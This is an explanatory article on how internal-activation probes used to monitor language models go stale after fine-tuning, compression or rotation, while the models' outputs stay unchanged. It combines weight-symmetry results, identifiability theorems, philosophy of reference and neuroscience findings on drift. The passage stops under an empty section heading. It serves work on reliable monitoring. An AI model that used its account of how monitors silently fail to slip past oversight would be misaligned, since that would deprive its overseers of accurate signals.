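# Referent drift under model updates: when a model passes the same tests but its internal representations no longer pick out the same things

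## What a representation refers to, and what a model update can change

Referent drift is a change in what a neural network's internal representation stands for, or in what a tool that reads the representation picks out, after someone fine-tunes, compresses or replaces the network. The network's answers can stay the same, so ordinary testing may not reveal the change. This mostly matters to people who monitor or steer language models through their internal states. Work on referent drift draws on recent experiments with updated models and on an older philosophical literature on why a state of mind is about one thing rather than another.

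A company might want to know when the text going through its language model contains personal data, such as a person's name beside a phone number. Its engineers collect examples with and without personal data, record the numbers the model computes internally for each one, and train a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers. The probe works well, so they put it into service. Later, another team fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it writes better customer letters. The new version passes every test of its output, and the company deploys it with the old probe still attached. A flag from the probe used to mean "personal data". It may still mean that, or it may now mean "long number" or "formal letter", and the company can't find out which by testing the model's answers.

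Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, built probes of this kind for four properties on two open models, then updated the models while keeping the probes fixed. After fine-tuning, many of the probes performed markedly worse, most often those for personal data.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called its activation. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, which is the running total of the outputs of all the layers so far. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

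A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If texts with personal data tend to lie towards one side of that space and texts without it towards the opposite side, the property varies along a direction in the space. The simplest way to find that direction is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other.

A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along such a direction. Write h(x) for the activation that a text x produces at the chosen layer. The probe's score is

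s(x) = w · h(x) + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The dot means that one multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training picks w and b so that labelled examples with the property score high and the others score low. To get a decision out of the score, engineers choose a threshold T and flag every text for which s(x) is at least T. In the setting that Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe, the deployer picks T so that the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, and then freezes both the probe and the threshold.

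*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to 2016 work by Alain and Bengio, who used them to find out what information a linear classifier could read from a fixed network, and where in the network. Researchers later turned probes into safety monitors, which have to stay accurate for whichever model is running rather than for one model on one occasion.

Suppose an update changes the activation of text x from h(x) to h(x) + δ(x). The frozen probe's score changes by w · δ(x), so a change at right angles to w doesn't affect the score, however large the change is. If the update adds the same amount to every text's score, the texts keep their order, but some that scored just below T now score above it. The usual measure of a probe's quality, the AUC, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It depends only on order,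 so a uniform shift doesn't change it. After one update that Shire and Kim examined, the share of harmless prompts that the frozen probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC hardly changed.

### The kinds of update

Duan defines an update as an operation that changes a model's weights or numerics but keeps its architecture and tokenizer interface. Because the architecture stays the same, one can still compare layer 12 of the old model with layer 12 of the new one.

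Quantisation saves memory by storing the weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which engineers can keep as a separate adapter or merge into the model. QLoRA does the same on top of a quantised model. Instruction tuning turns a model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights towards outputs that earn a reward, and further pretraining trains the model on more raw text. A new release may combine several of these methods. If the new model has a different architecture, its layers no longer line up with the old model's, and the old probe may not fit.

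The kinds of update also differ in what their designers try to preserve. Duan points out that quantisation aims to keep input–output behaviour the same, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

### What makes a state about something

Whether the company's probe still detects personal data depends on what makes an internal state about personal data. Philosophers have worked on this question for human thought, and three of their answers also apply to networks.

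The simplest account of reference is covariation, on which a state is about whatever reliably accompanies it. In this sense, tree rings stand for years of growth, and smoke stands for fire. A direction in a model would stand for personal data if activations lie far along it exactly when the text contains personal data. But most states accompany several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental state that dogs usually set off, but that a fox in poor light sets off too. One can say that the state means "dog" and the fox causes an error, or that it means "dog or fox" and there is no error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

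Probes have the same problem. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these, and Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm. In a data set where the prompts that sound harmful are exactly the ones that are harmful, the two properties are coextensive, so no score on that set can show which one a probe detects.

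In causal theories, what a representation refers to depends instead on its history. A photograph is of Judy, and not of her identical twin Trudy, because Judy played the right part in producing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), teleosemantic theories hold that a representation's content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. Natural selection can supply these functions in animals, and training is the obvious candidate in a network. A direction would stand for personal data if training kept it because distinguishing personal data from other data improved the model's predictions. An update adds to the training history, and philosophers have no agreed rule for when later training outweighs earlier training. The history also can't be recovered from the finished model alone, since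 two files with identical weights can have different histories.

One can also identify what a state represents by looking at its effects downstream. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) takes up the philosopher Ruth Millikan's distinction between the producer of a signal and its consumer. When a monkey calls and others respond, the behaviour of the monkeys that respond fixes what the call means. Papineau's account is teleosemantic, so use and function overlap. In a model, the earlier layers are the producers and the later layers are the consumers. Suppose that high values along the personal-data direction used to make the later layers leave names out of the answer, and that after fine-tuning the same values make them format the text as a form letter. On this account, the content has changed. The activations at that layer are the same, so the probe, which reads only that layer,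 would give the same scores as before.

The accounts can therefore disagree about a single update, and different evidence bears on each. Comparing scores with labels tests covariation. To test use, researchers have to change an activation and check whether the output changes accordingly. Measurements on the finished model provide only indirect evidence about history.

### Reference maintenance

A laptop's battery reading refers to the battery's charge through a series of links, each of which has to hold. The 84% on the screen depends most directly on the number a display routine received from a controller, which estimated the charge from measurements of current and from the last time the battery was full. The user cares about the charge itself. The link between the routine and the screen is short and hard to break, but an ageing cell, a faulty sensor or a replacement battery can break the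 longer link to the charge while the screen still shows a plausible number. Engineers guard against this with recalibration and error checks. This is reference maintenance, the work of keeping a local reading tied to a distant thing as conditions change.

The same is true of a probe. Its score gives the activation's position along w by arithmetic, and no update can change that. In the model on which the engineers trained the probe, a high position also went with personal data. If they update the model and keep the old probe, that association may no longer hold, just as an old calibration may not hold for a new battery. Whether the texts they labelled as personal data match what the company's lawyers mean by the term is a separate question.

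### Shifts of reference with nothing changed inside

A well-known group of thought experiments suggests that an internal state can stay the same without keeping its meaning, so comparing old and new activations may not settle what an update has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) retells the most famous one, in which a remote planet called Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps run with a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth are internally the same, yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his double's refers to XYZ. The conclusion, called externalism, is that the environment helps determine what a thought is about.

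In slow switching, a variant that the philosopher Tyler Burge discussed in 1988, Oscar is moved to Twin Earth in his sleep. At first his word "water" still refers to the liquid on Earth, but as he drinks XYZ and talks about it with people there, the word comes to refer to XYZ. Oscar doesn't notice the change and could not discover it by examining his own thoughts. This can also happen with ordinary words. "Chicory" and "endive" have swapped meanings between American and British English, so an American who moves to Britain and cannot tell the two salad greens apart may end up talking about the other plant.

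Philosophers disagree about what happens to Oscar's old concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* distinguishes conceptual replacement, in which the new concept displaces the old one, from conceptual addition, in which Oscar has both and cannot tell them apart. Similarly, in fine-tuning, a new feature can replace an old one or appear beside it.

A name's referent can also change without anyone intending it. Gareth Evans raised the case of "Madagascar" in 1973 against the theory that a name refers to whatever its first users attached it to, as long as each later speaker means to use it as the previous one did. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) gives a simplified version, in which sailors use the name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo picks it up and intends to use it as they do, but believes that the place is an island. Readers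 and mapmakers follow him in good faith, and today the name refers to the island. The true history is more complicated, and *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess, 2014) puts the decisive shift in the 16th century. By analogy, a developer who checks each version of a model only against the previous one has no guarantee that the tenth version agrees with the first.

Michaelson defends the causal theory by arguing that later events can settle what an earlier use of a name referred to. Polo's remark became a step towards a new use of the name, rather than a mere mistake, because of what mapmakers and sailors did afterwards. Similarly, if a model's personal-data direction begins to respond to order numbers, further training may determine whether that response is a fault in detecting personal data or the start of a different function.

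Some philosophers, including John Searle and Noam Chomsky, reject the externalist argument, and others hold that thoughts also have a "narrow" content that does not depend on the environment. The practical point holds either way, because a change inside a model is also poor evidence that what it represents has changed. Tsatsos found that the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between base models and their successors, while the AUC of an unchanged probe moved by no more than 0.027 on the main test set.

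### Whether language models refer at all

All this assumes that a language model's states can be about something, which is disputed. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views into five. Searle, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, hold that such systems have syntax but no semantics. Others hold that the models have inferential semantics, a grasp of how expressions relate to one another, but do not refer to the world. The remaining three views accept that models can refer but disagree about why. One attributes reference to internal structure that resembles the structure of the world, another to the models' place in chains of human communication, and the third limits it to chatbots that have learned from human feedback. Søgaard objects that, on the chatbot view, two models with identical weights could differ in whether they refer, and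 argues that reference comes from both internal structure and external causes.

A much weaker notion is enough for studying model updates. A state tracks property P rather than property Q if, on inputs where only one of them is present, the state follows P. For example, a direction tracks personal data rather than long numbers if it is low for an order confirmation with a long number and no personal data, and high for a note with someone's name and home address but no long number. Even someone who thinks that models are all syntax can accept this, just as anyone can accept that a thermometer tracks temperature rather than humidity. Because the notion is comparative, it rules out only the alternatives that somebody thought to test and doesn't identify one true referent.

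### Relocation, referent change and erasure

An update can relocate a representation, change its referent, or erase it. In relocation, the updated model still represents the same thing, but in other neurons or along another direction. In referent change, the same neurons or direction now track something different. In erasure, nothing in the updated model tracks the old referent.

A toy model whose activations have only two numbers shows the difference. The probe flags a text if the first number is at least 1. The first column of activations is for a text with a name and phone number, and the second is for an order confirmation with a long number but no personal data.

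| After the update | Name and phone number | Order confirmation | Other text | What the old probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Personal data |
| Relocation | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Nothing |
| Referent change | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | Long numbers |
| Erasure | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Nothing |
| Uniform shift | (3.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | Everything |

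The old probe cannot distinguish relocation from erasure. In this example, a new probe trained on the updated model can, because it would find the property in the second number after relocation and nowhere after erasure. In a real network, failing to find the property is weaker evidence of erasure, because the information may survive in a form that a linear probe cannot read. When Duan retrained probes on updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, and Duan concludes that the failures are often "drift rather than erasure". The result is evidence against erasure, but it does not show whether the old and new probes track personal data or something that merely correlates with it in the labelled examples.

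Referent change can be the hardest of these to notice. If the test set contains no order confirmations, the old probe scores perfectly and raises false alarms only in use. An update can also cause referent change and relocation together, when the model starts representing personal data with the second number and long numbers with the first.

A tool going stale differs from all three. People decide what the label on a probe means, and the probe is stale when its readings no longer match that label to the standard its makers set. The uniform shift makes the probe useless at its threshold, although the model still tracks the same property along the same direction. Conversely, the probes that Tsatsos carried over kept their AUC even though the direction had turned.

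"Referent drift" is a descriptive label for this family of changes, not an established term. The literature has names for parts of it. Duan uses "monitor staleness", and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses "probe staleness"; both terms describe the monitoring tool. Duan attributes most of the staleness to representational drift, which is close to relocation. Tsatsos reports that Galichin and colleagues use "feature drift" for features of a base model that remain relevant in its chat version but respond in different patterns. This drift may involve referent change. An ontological crisis arises when an agent defines a goal in terms of one model of the world and then replaces that model with another.

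## Why identical outputs leave the internals open

The company in the opening example checked its fine-tuned model's answers. But a model's activations affect its answers only through later layers, so if the activations change and those layers compensate, the answers stay the same. Even comparing exact probabilities on every possible input can miss such changes, and testing a limited set of inputs can miss many more.

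### Symmetries of the weights

Suppose one layer of a network computes an activation h, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Take any invertible matrix A, which is a matrix whose effect a second matrix, A⁻¹, undoes. If the activation becomes Ah and the weights become WA⁻¹, the next layer computes

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

which is what it computed before. The two networks therefore give the same output on every input, including inputs that nobody will ever test.

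The old probe's score does change, from w · h + b to w · Ah + b. The new score equals (Aᵀw) · h + b, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. In terms of the old activations, the probe now measures along the direction Aᵀw instead of w. A new probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw would give the old scores, but building it requires knowing A, and the outputs contain no information about A.

The network can produce Ah only if its earlier weights change too, which limits the choice of A. Many layers apply their weights and then pass each resulting number through a fixed function σ, called the activation function. A change A made before σ carries through only if some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which matrices meet this condition for several activation functions in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*.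 For ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, A can reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, A can only reorder them.

One can check the ReLU case by hand. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes it out for a network with one hidden layer, whose output is a sum with one term per neuron:

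Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, a constant bⱼ and outgoing weights aⱼ. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of a sum, so the output stays the same. Multiplying wⱼ and bⱼ by 10 makes the ReLU's value ten times as large, and dividing aⱼ by 10 cancels the change. But a probe that reads neuron j directly also gets a value ten times as large. A harmless text that used to score 0.3 against a threshold of 1 now scores 3, so the probe flags it.

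Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed the activations at one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The retrained network lost much less accuracy when the transformation randomly reordered and scaled the activations than when it randomly rotated them, as the theory predicts.

ReLU networks can have further symmetries. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways these arise and proves that a non-negligible share of possible weight settings has none. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has a general description of the symmetries in networks with more than one hidden layer.

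### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream of a language model has no activation function of its own. Each block reads from the stream through one set of weights and writes to it through another. The only obstacle to a general A is the normalisation step between blocks, which rescales the activation.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) showed in *SliceGPT* that RMSNorm, a common form of this step, allows any orthogonal matrix Q, that is, any rotation or reflection. In its basic form, RMSNorm divides an activation by its length. Q doesn't change the length, so applying it before or after normalising gives the same result. One can therefore rotate the whole stream by applying Q to the matrix that turns tokens into activations and to everything else that writes to the stream, and the inverse, Qᵀ, to everything that reads from it, including the last matrix, which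 produces the output scores. The model then gives the same output as before for every text.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and one has to move these gains into the neighbouring weights before rotating. LayerNorm, another common form of normalization, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer works. Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights too.

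If the gains stay where they are, far fewer changes to the internals preserve the outputs. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026), one can then generally reorder the coordinates of a model with RMSNorm and reverse the sign of any of them, while in a model with LayerNorm one can reorder the coordinates but must reverse either all the signs or none. Coordinate 17 of one model can therefore be coordinate 203 of another with its sign reversed, although both compute the same function. Sweeney applied random permitted changes to seven models, and their output scores moved by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. Reversing signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved the scores by 105.8.

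Engineers do rotate models in practice. SliceGPT, a compression method, rotates the activations until the least important directions line up with single coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to remove up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been trained for. The rotation alone would break most frozen probes without changing any answers. Sweeney found, however, that models descended from the same base mostly keep their coordinates in place, so a probe's failure after ordinary fine-tuning usually needs an explanation other than a wholesale reordering of coordinates.

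### What equal probabilities settle

The reverse question is how far the internals of two models can differ if their outputs are equal. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answered it for the last representation before the output. In a language model, this is the final activation f(x) that the model computes for a text x. Each token y in the vocabulary has a vector g(y) of the same length, M. The probability that y comes next is

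p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σₖ exp(f(x) · g(k))

where the sum runs over all tokens k.

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every text and every token. Pick two tokens, a and b. The ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models, and the sum cancels out of the ratio. Taking logarithms gives

(g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x)

If M is 1, every quantity here is a single number. Should g(a) − g(b) be 2 in the first model and 4 in the second, then f′(x) is half of f(x) for every text. For larger M, one needs M equations of this kind. Choose M pairs of tokens, and write the first model's difference vectors as the columns of a matrix L and the second model's as the columns of L′. The equations become

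L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x)

and, if L and L′ are invertible,

f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ

A is invertible and doesn't depend on x, so the same matrix converts the activation of every text. Roeder and colleagues call this linear identifiability.

The diversity condition is the assumption that one can find M pairs for which both matrices are invertible. It requires at least M + 1 tokens whose vectors differ in M independent directions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 easily meets this condition, because its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than the dimension of its representations. A classifier with two possible answers and a final activation of 4,096 numbers doesn't meet it. Equal outputs then give one equation in 4,096 unknowns, which leaves most of the activation free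 to change.

Where the condition holds, anything a linear probe could read from the old model's final activation can still be read from the new model's. If a probe with weights w could read personal data there in the old model, a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw gets exactly the same scores in the new one. But the update may have changed which direction encodes that data, and the old direction may now track some other property.

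Roeder and colleagues also tested how closely trained models approach this ideal. They trained two word-prediction models on the same data, each with two-dimensional representations. The representations looked different when plotted, but a fitted linear map laid one set almost on top of the other. In further experiments, more data, larger networks and longer training brought representations closer to a linear match.

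The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, where engineers often attach their probes, and Nielsen and colleagues call extending it to those layers an open problem. The theorem also requires exactly equal output probabilities on all inputs, and normal fine-tuning changes those probabilities at least slightly.

### Nearly equal probabilities

Nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee a nearly linear relation between two models' representations, at least when closeness is measured in the usual way, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, with each token weighted by its probability in the first model, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Nielsen and colleagues proved that for any positive bound, however small, there are two models whose KL divergence is below it and whose final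 activations are far from any linear match.

In the first model of such a pair, all the token vectors have the same length, and each text's activation points closest to the vector of its most probable token. The second model has the same vectors shuffled among the tokens, and each text's activation moves with the vector of its top token. The nearest neighbour of "truck" might change from "ship" to "horse". With a suitable shuffle, no linear map connects the two sets of activations. As the token vectors are made longer, both models put more of the probability on the same top token and disagree only about tokens that are unlikely in both. The KL divergence gives those tokens almost no weight, so it shrinks towards zero while the activations stay the same.

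As Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the activations, which is 1 when a linear map connects them, stayed at or below 0.001.

They found a similar reshuffling in trained networks. Two image classifiers, trained separately on the CIFAR-10 photographs with two-dimensional representations, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. The cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one classifier, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. These classifiers show that equally good models can have different internals. They are weaker evidence about models whose probabilities almost coincide, because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small.

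Nielsen and colleagues then defined a measure that does give a guarantee, the log-likelihood variance distance. It compares logarithms of probabilities without weighting them by the probabilities themselves. If a token's probability is one in a million in one model and one in a billion in the other, the KL divergence barely registers the difference, but this distance can be large. For a model p and a fixed reference token y₀, let ψ(y; p) be the standard deviation, over texts, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x). The main term of the distance is the standard deviation, again over texts, of

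log p(y|x) / ψ(y; p) − log p′(y|x) / ψ(y; p′)

at the token where it is largest. The full definition also includes the corresponding expression with y₀ in the two numerators, a similar term with the roles of texts and tokens exchanged, and two terms with a small weight that make the whole a proper distance.

If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nielsen and colleagues measure dissimilarity after multiplying each model's activations by its own matrix Lᵀ, which removes the differences that linear identifiability allows. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two-dimensional representations and about 0.00012 for 4,096-dimensional ones. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 classifiers were too far apart for it to apply. In synthetic experiments with networks between 16 and 256 neurons wide, the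 wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, so the problem may be milder in large models than the worst case suggests. An engineer who wants to use output comparisons as evidence about the final activation should at least compare log probabilities across the vocabulary, including the tokens that the model almost never picks.

### Passing a finite test

Companies usually test much less than this: they run a fixed list of inputs and check the answers. A model with a two-number activation is enough to show what such a test can miss.

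Let p be 1 if a text contains personal data and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if it contains a formatted number, such as a phone number or an order number. Here p no longer stands for a probability. The base model's activation is h = (p, s). The model outputs the first coordinate, which correctly indicates whether the text contains personal data. The company's probe also reads the first coordinate.

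Update A changes the activation to (s, p) and swaps the output weights, so the model still outputs p, now from the second coordinate. Update B changes the activation to (s, s), and the model outputs s. Each cell of the table gives the model's output, then the frozen probe's score.

| Text | p | s | Base model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
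| Name and phone number | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Name and home address | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Order confirmation | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the test set contains only texts like the first two, in which p equals s. Then both updates pass. The frozen probe also gives the right score on every test input, even though it reads s after either update.

Update A moves p to the second coordinate. This is a permutation, one of the exact symmetries, so only the probe is wrong. The model is right on all four kinds of text, and no test of its outputs could reveal the swap. Update B erases p. Both coordinates hold s, so no new probe could recover personal data from them, and the output that the company still labels "personal data" now follows formatted numbers. A single home address in the test set would expose this, so it matters to include inputs that separate p from s.

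Comparing the models' activations on the same test set doesn't help. The activations on the first two rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1) in all three models, so anyone who fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones on these texts would conclude that nothing had changed. Passing the test set also doesn't show that the base model was right, since a model that had always reported formatted numbers would have passed too.

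With a larger random sample, engineers can bound how often Update B goes wrong in ordinary use. If they draw 3,000 texts at random from real traffic and the model answers all of them correctly, they can be about 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such texts. This doesn't bound the probe's errors under Update A, because the model could pass any number of output tests while the probe fails on every address and every order confirmation.

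### Two networks that draw the same skull

The two-coordinate model is invented, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, built real networks that behave alike but differ greatly inside. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position as input and returning that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel shows everything it does on the grid. Plotting an internal neuron's values across the grid gives a picture of that neuron too.

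The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and the two pictures look the same.

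In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's neurons instead show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull become symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, in which information about one thing is split into disconnected pieces and things that ought to be independent interfere with each other.

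To see whether the difference mattered, they varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights altered the height of the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as having the same outputs but responding differently to intervention. Fine-tuning and steering both intervene on a language model's internals, so two versions with the same outputs could react differently to them.

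Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the trained network holds the same neat features in a rotated form, because many of its internal patterns are fine-grained and bear little resemblance to a skull. The symmetries described earlier would allow such a rotation, and pictures of single neurons could obscure it. But the difference remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with principal components in place of neurons, and when they varied the weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any choice of coordinates.

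The experiment covers only three pictures, and the trained networks started from random weights, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its predecessor. So it shows that networks with the same behaviour can have very different internals, but not how often an update causes this. The paper's evidence for language models is indirect. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs of fracture become rarer as models grow, but argue that the fracture itself could persist.

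### Many explanations of one network

Even within a single network, fixed weights do not always settle what the parts represent. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list all or nearly all of its possible explanations and count how many passed standard interpretability tests.

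"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" first searches a network for circuits, which are parts that still compute XOR after everything else is removed. It finds 85 that do so perfectly. For each circuit, it then counts the consistent ways to assign a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. The circuits have an average of 535.8 such assignments each.

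Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. An algorithm can compute XOR as "either input, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test for a causal match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the activations, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed perfectly, with some for each algorithm.

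Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to four tasks, but not to one.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they ask anyone who believes so to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it.

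The ambiguity matters when comparing two versions of a model, even on the pragmatic view. If a search finds one circuit for detecting personal data before the update and a different one afterwards, the model may not have changed, because the old version may have contained both. It is safer to test the circuit found in the old version on the new one.

### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the same difficulty about language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He argued that the truth of all our sentences could not fix what our words refer to. Any one-to-one reshuffling of the objects in the world gives a second scheme of reference, in which each name refers to whatever replaces its original object and each predicate applies to the replacements of the things it used to apply to. If a cherry replaces Felix the cat, "Felix" now refers to the cherry and "cat"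 applies to it, so "Felix is a cat" is still true. Every other sentence keeps its truth value in the same way, so we cannot tell the two schemes apart from any list of true sentences, however long. The changes to names and predicates cancel out, just as A and A⁻¹ do between an activation and the next layer's weights.

The usual reply is that words don't only appear in true sentences but are also causally linked to things. Cats lead people to say "cat", and cherries generally don't. If reference has to respect such links, most of the reshuffled schemes are ruled out. Putnam objected that this is "just more theory", since one can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. David Lewis, among others, answered that the causal theory requires words to actually stand in a causal relation to things, which is more than requiring the sentence "words stand in a causal relation to things"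 to come out true.

Engineers can check the causal links in a network directly, without interpreting its outputs. Under Update A, adding an order number to a text raises the first coordinate and adding a home address raises the second, which reveals the swap that was hidden in the outputs. They can also change the second coordinate and see how the output changes. But causal links don't rule out every reinterpretation, because the disjunction problem remains wherever two properties always occur together.

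## What moves inside a model while its behaviour holds

The symmetries of a network's weights allow its internals to change while its outputs stay the same. Whether trained networks actually change in this way has to be measured. Neuroscientists studied the question before engineers did, by recording neural activity in animals that performed a task equally well week after week.

### Drifting neurons in mice

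Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed the same neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for a month. The mice had already learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right according to a visual cue. On any one day, a neuron tended to fire at a particular place in the maze. Over weeks, many neurons lost that preference or acquired a different one, while other neurons began firing at the places they had preferred. The mice kept performing as before, and information about the task remained readable from the whole population for more than a week. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

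Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed the same recordings in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*. Of the neurons that strongly preferred one location, 60% had changed their preference after two weeks and 80% after 30 days. The researchers fitted linear decoders, in effect probes, to estimate the mouse's position, speed or heading from the neurons' activity. A decoder fitted to one day's data did worse on days further from that day. A single decoder fitted to several days together worked on all of them, though slightly worse than a separate decoder for each day.

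As with any probe, drift at right angles to a decoder's weights does not reduce its accuracy. Only a small part of the drift lay along the directions that encode behaviour, though more than chance would produce, so whatever reads these neurons in the brain has to adjust. Rule and colleagues calculated that changing the decoder's weights by about 12% to 25% per session would make it as accurate as one refitted each day.

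*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) simulates drift in a network's hidden layer. The network performs well as long as continued training realigns the output weights with that layer, but performance falls sharply if the output weights are frozen while the layer drifts at random. An old probe on an updated language model is like those frozen weights. Training adjusts the model's later layers because their errors raise the loss, but the loss doesn't depend on the probe, so training doesn't adjust it.

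Some structure survives drift. *Statistical learning and representational drift* (Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel, 2025) compares this to rotating a chess pawn with points marked on it, which changes the points' coordinates but not the distances between them. In the auditory cortex of mice, individual neurons changed their responses to pure tones over several days, but tones that evoked similar patterns of activity at the start mostly still did at the end.

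Drift is not universal. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, mention bats whose neurons keep very stable preferences along fixed flight routes, and face-selective neurons in primates that stay the same for months. They reserve the term for cumulative changes that don't affect task performance, which separates drift from learning and forgetting. This definition assumes that the animal's input and behaviour are identical at both recordings, but they rarely are. For example, *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) traces part of the effect to changes in how animals sample what they see. This problem disappears with a language model, because a researcher can give two versions the same text.

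### Movement among equally good solutions

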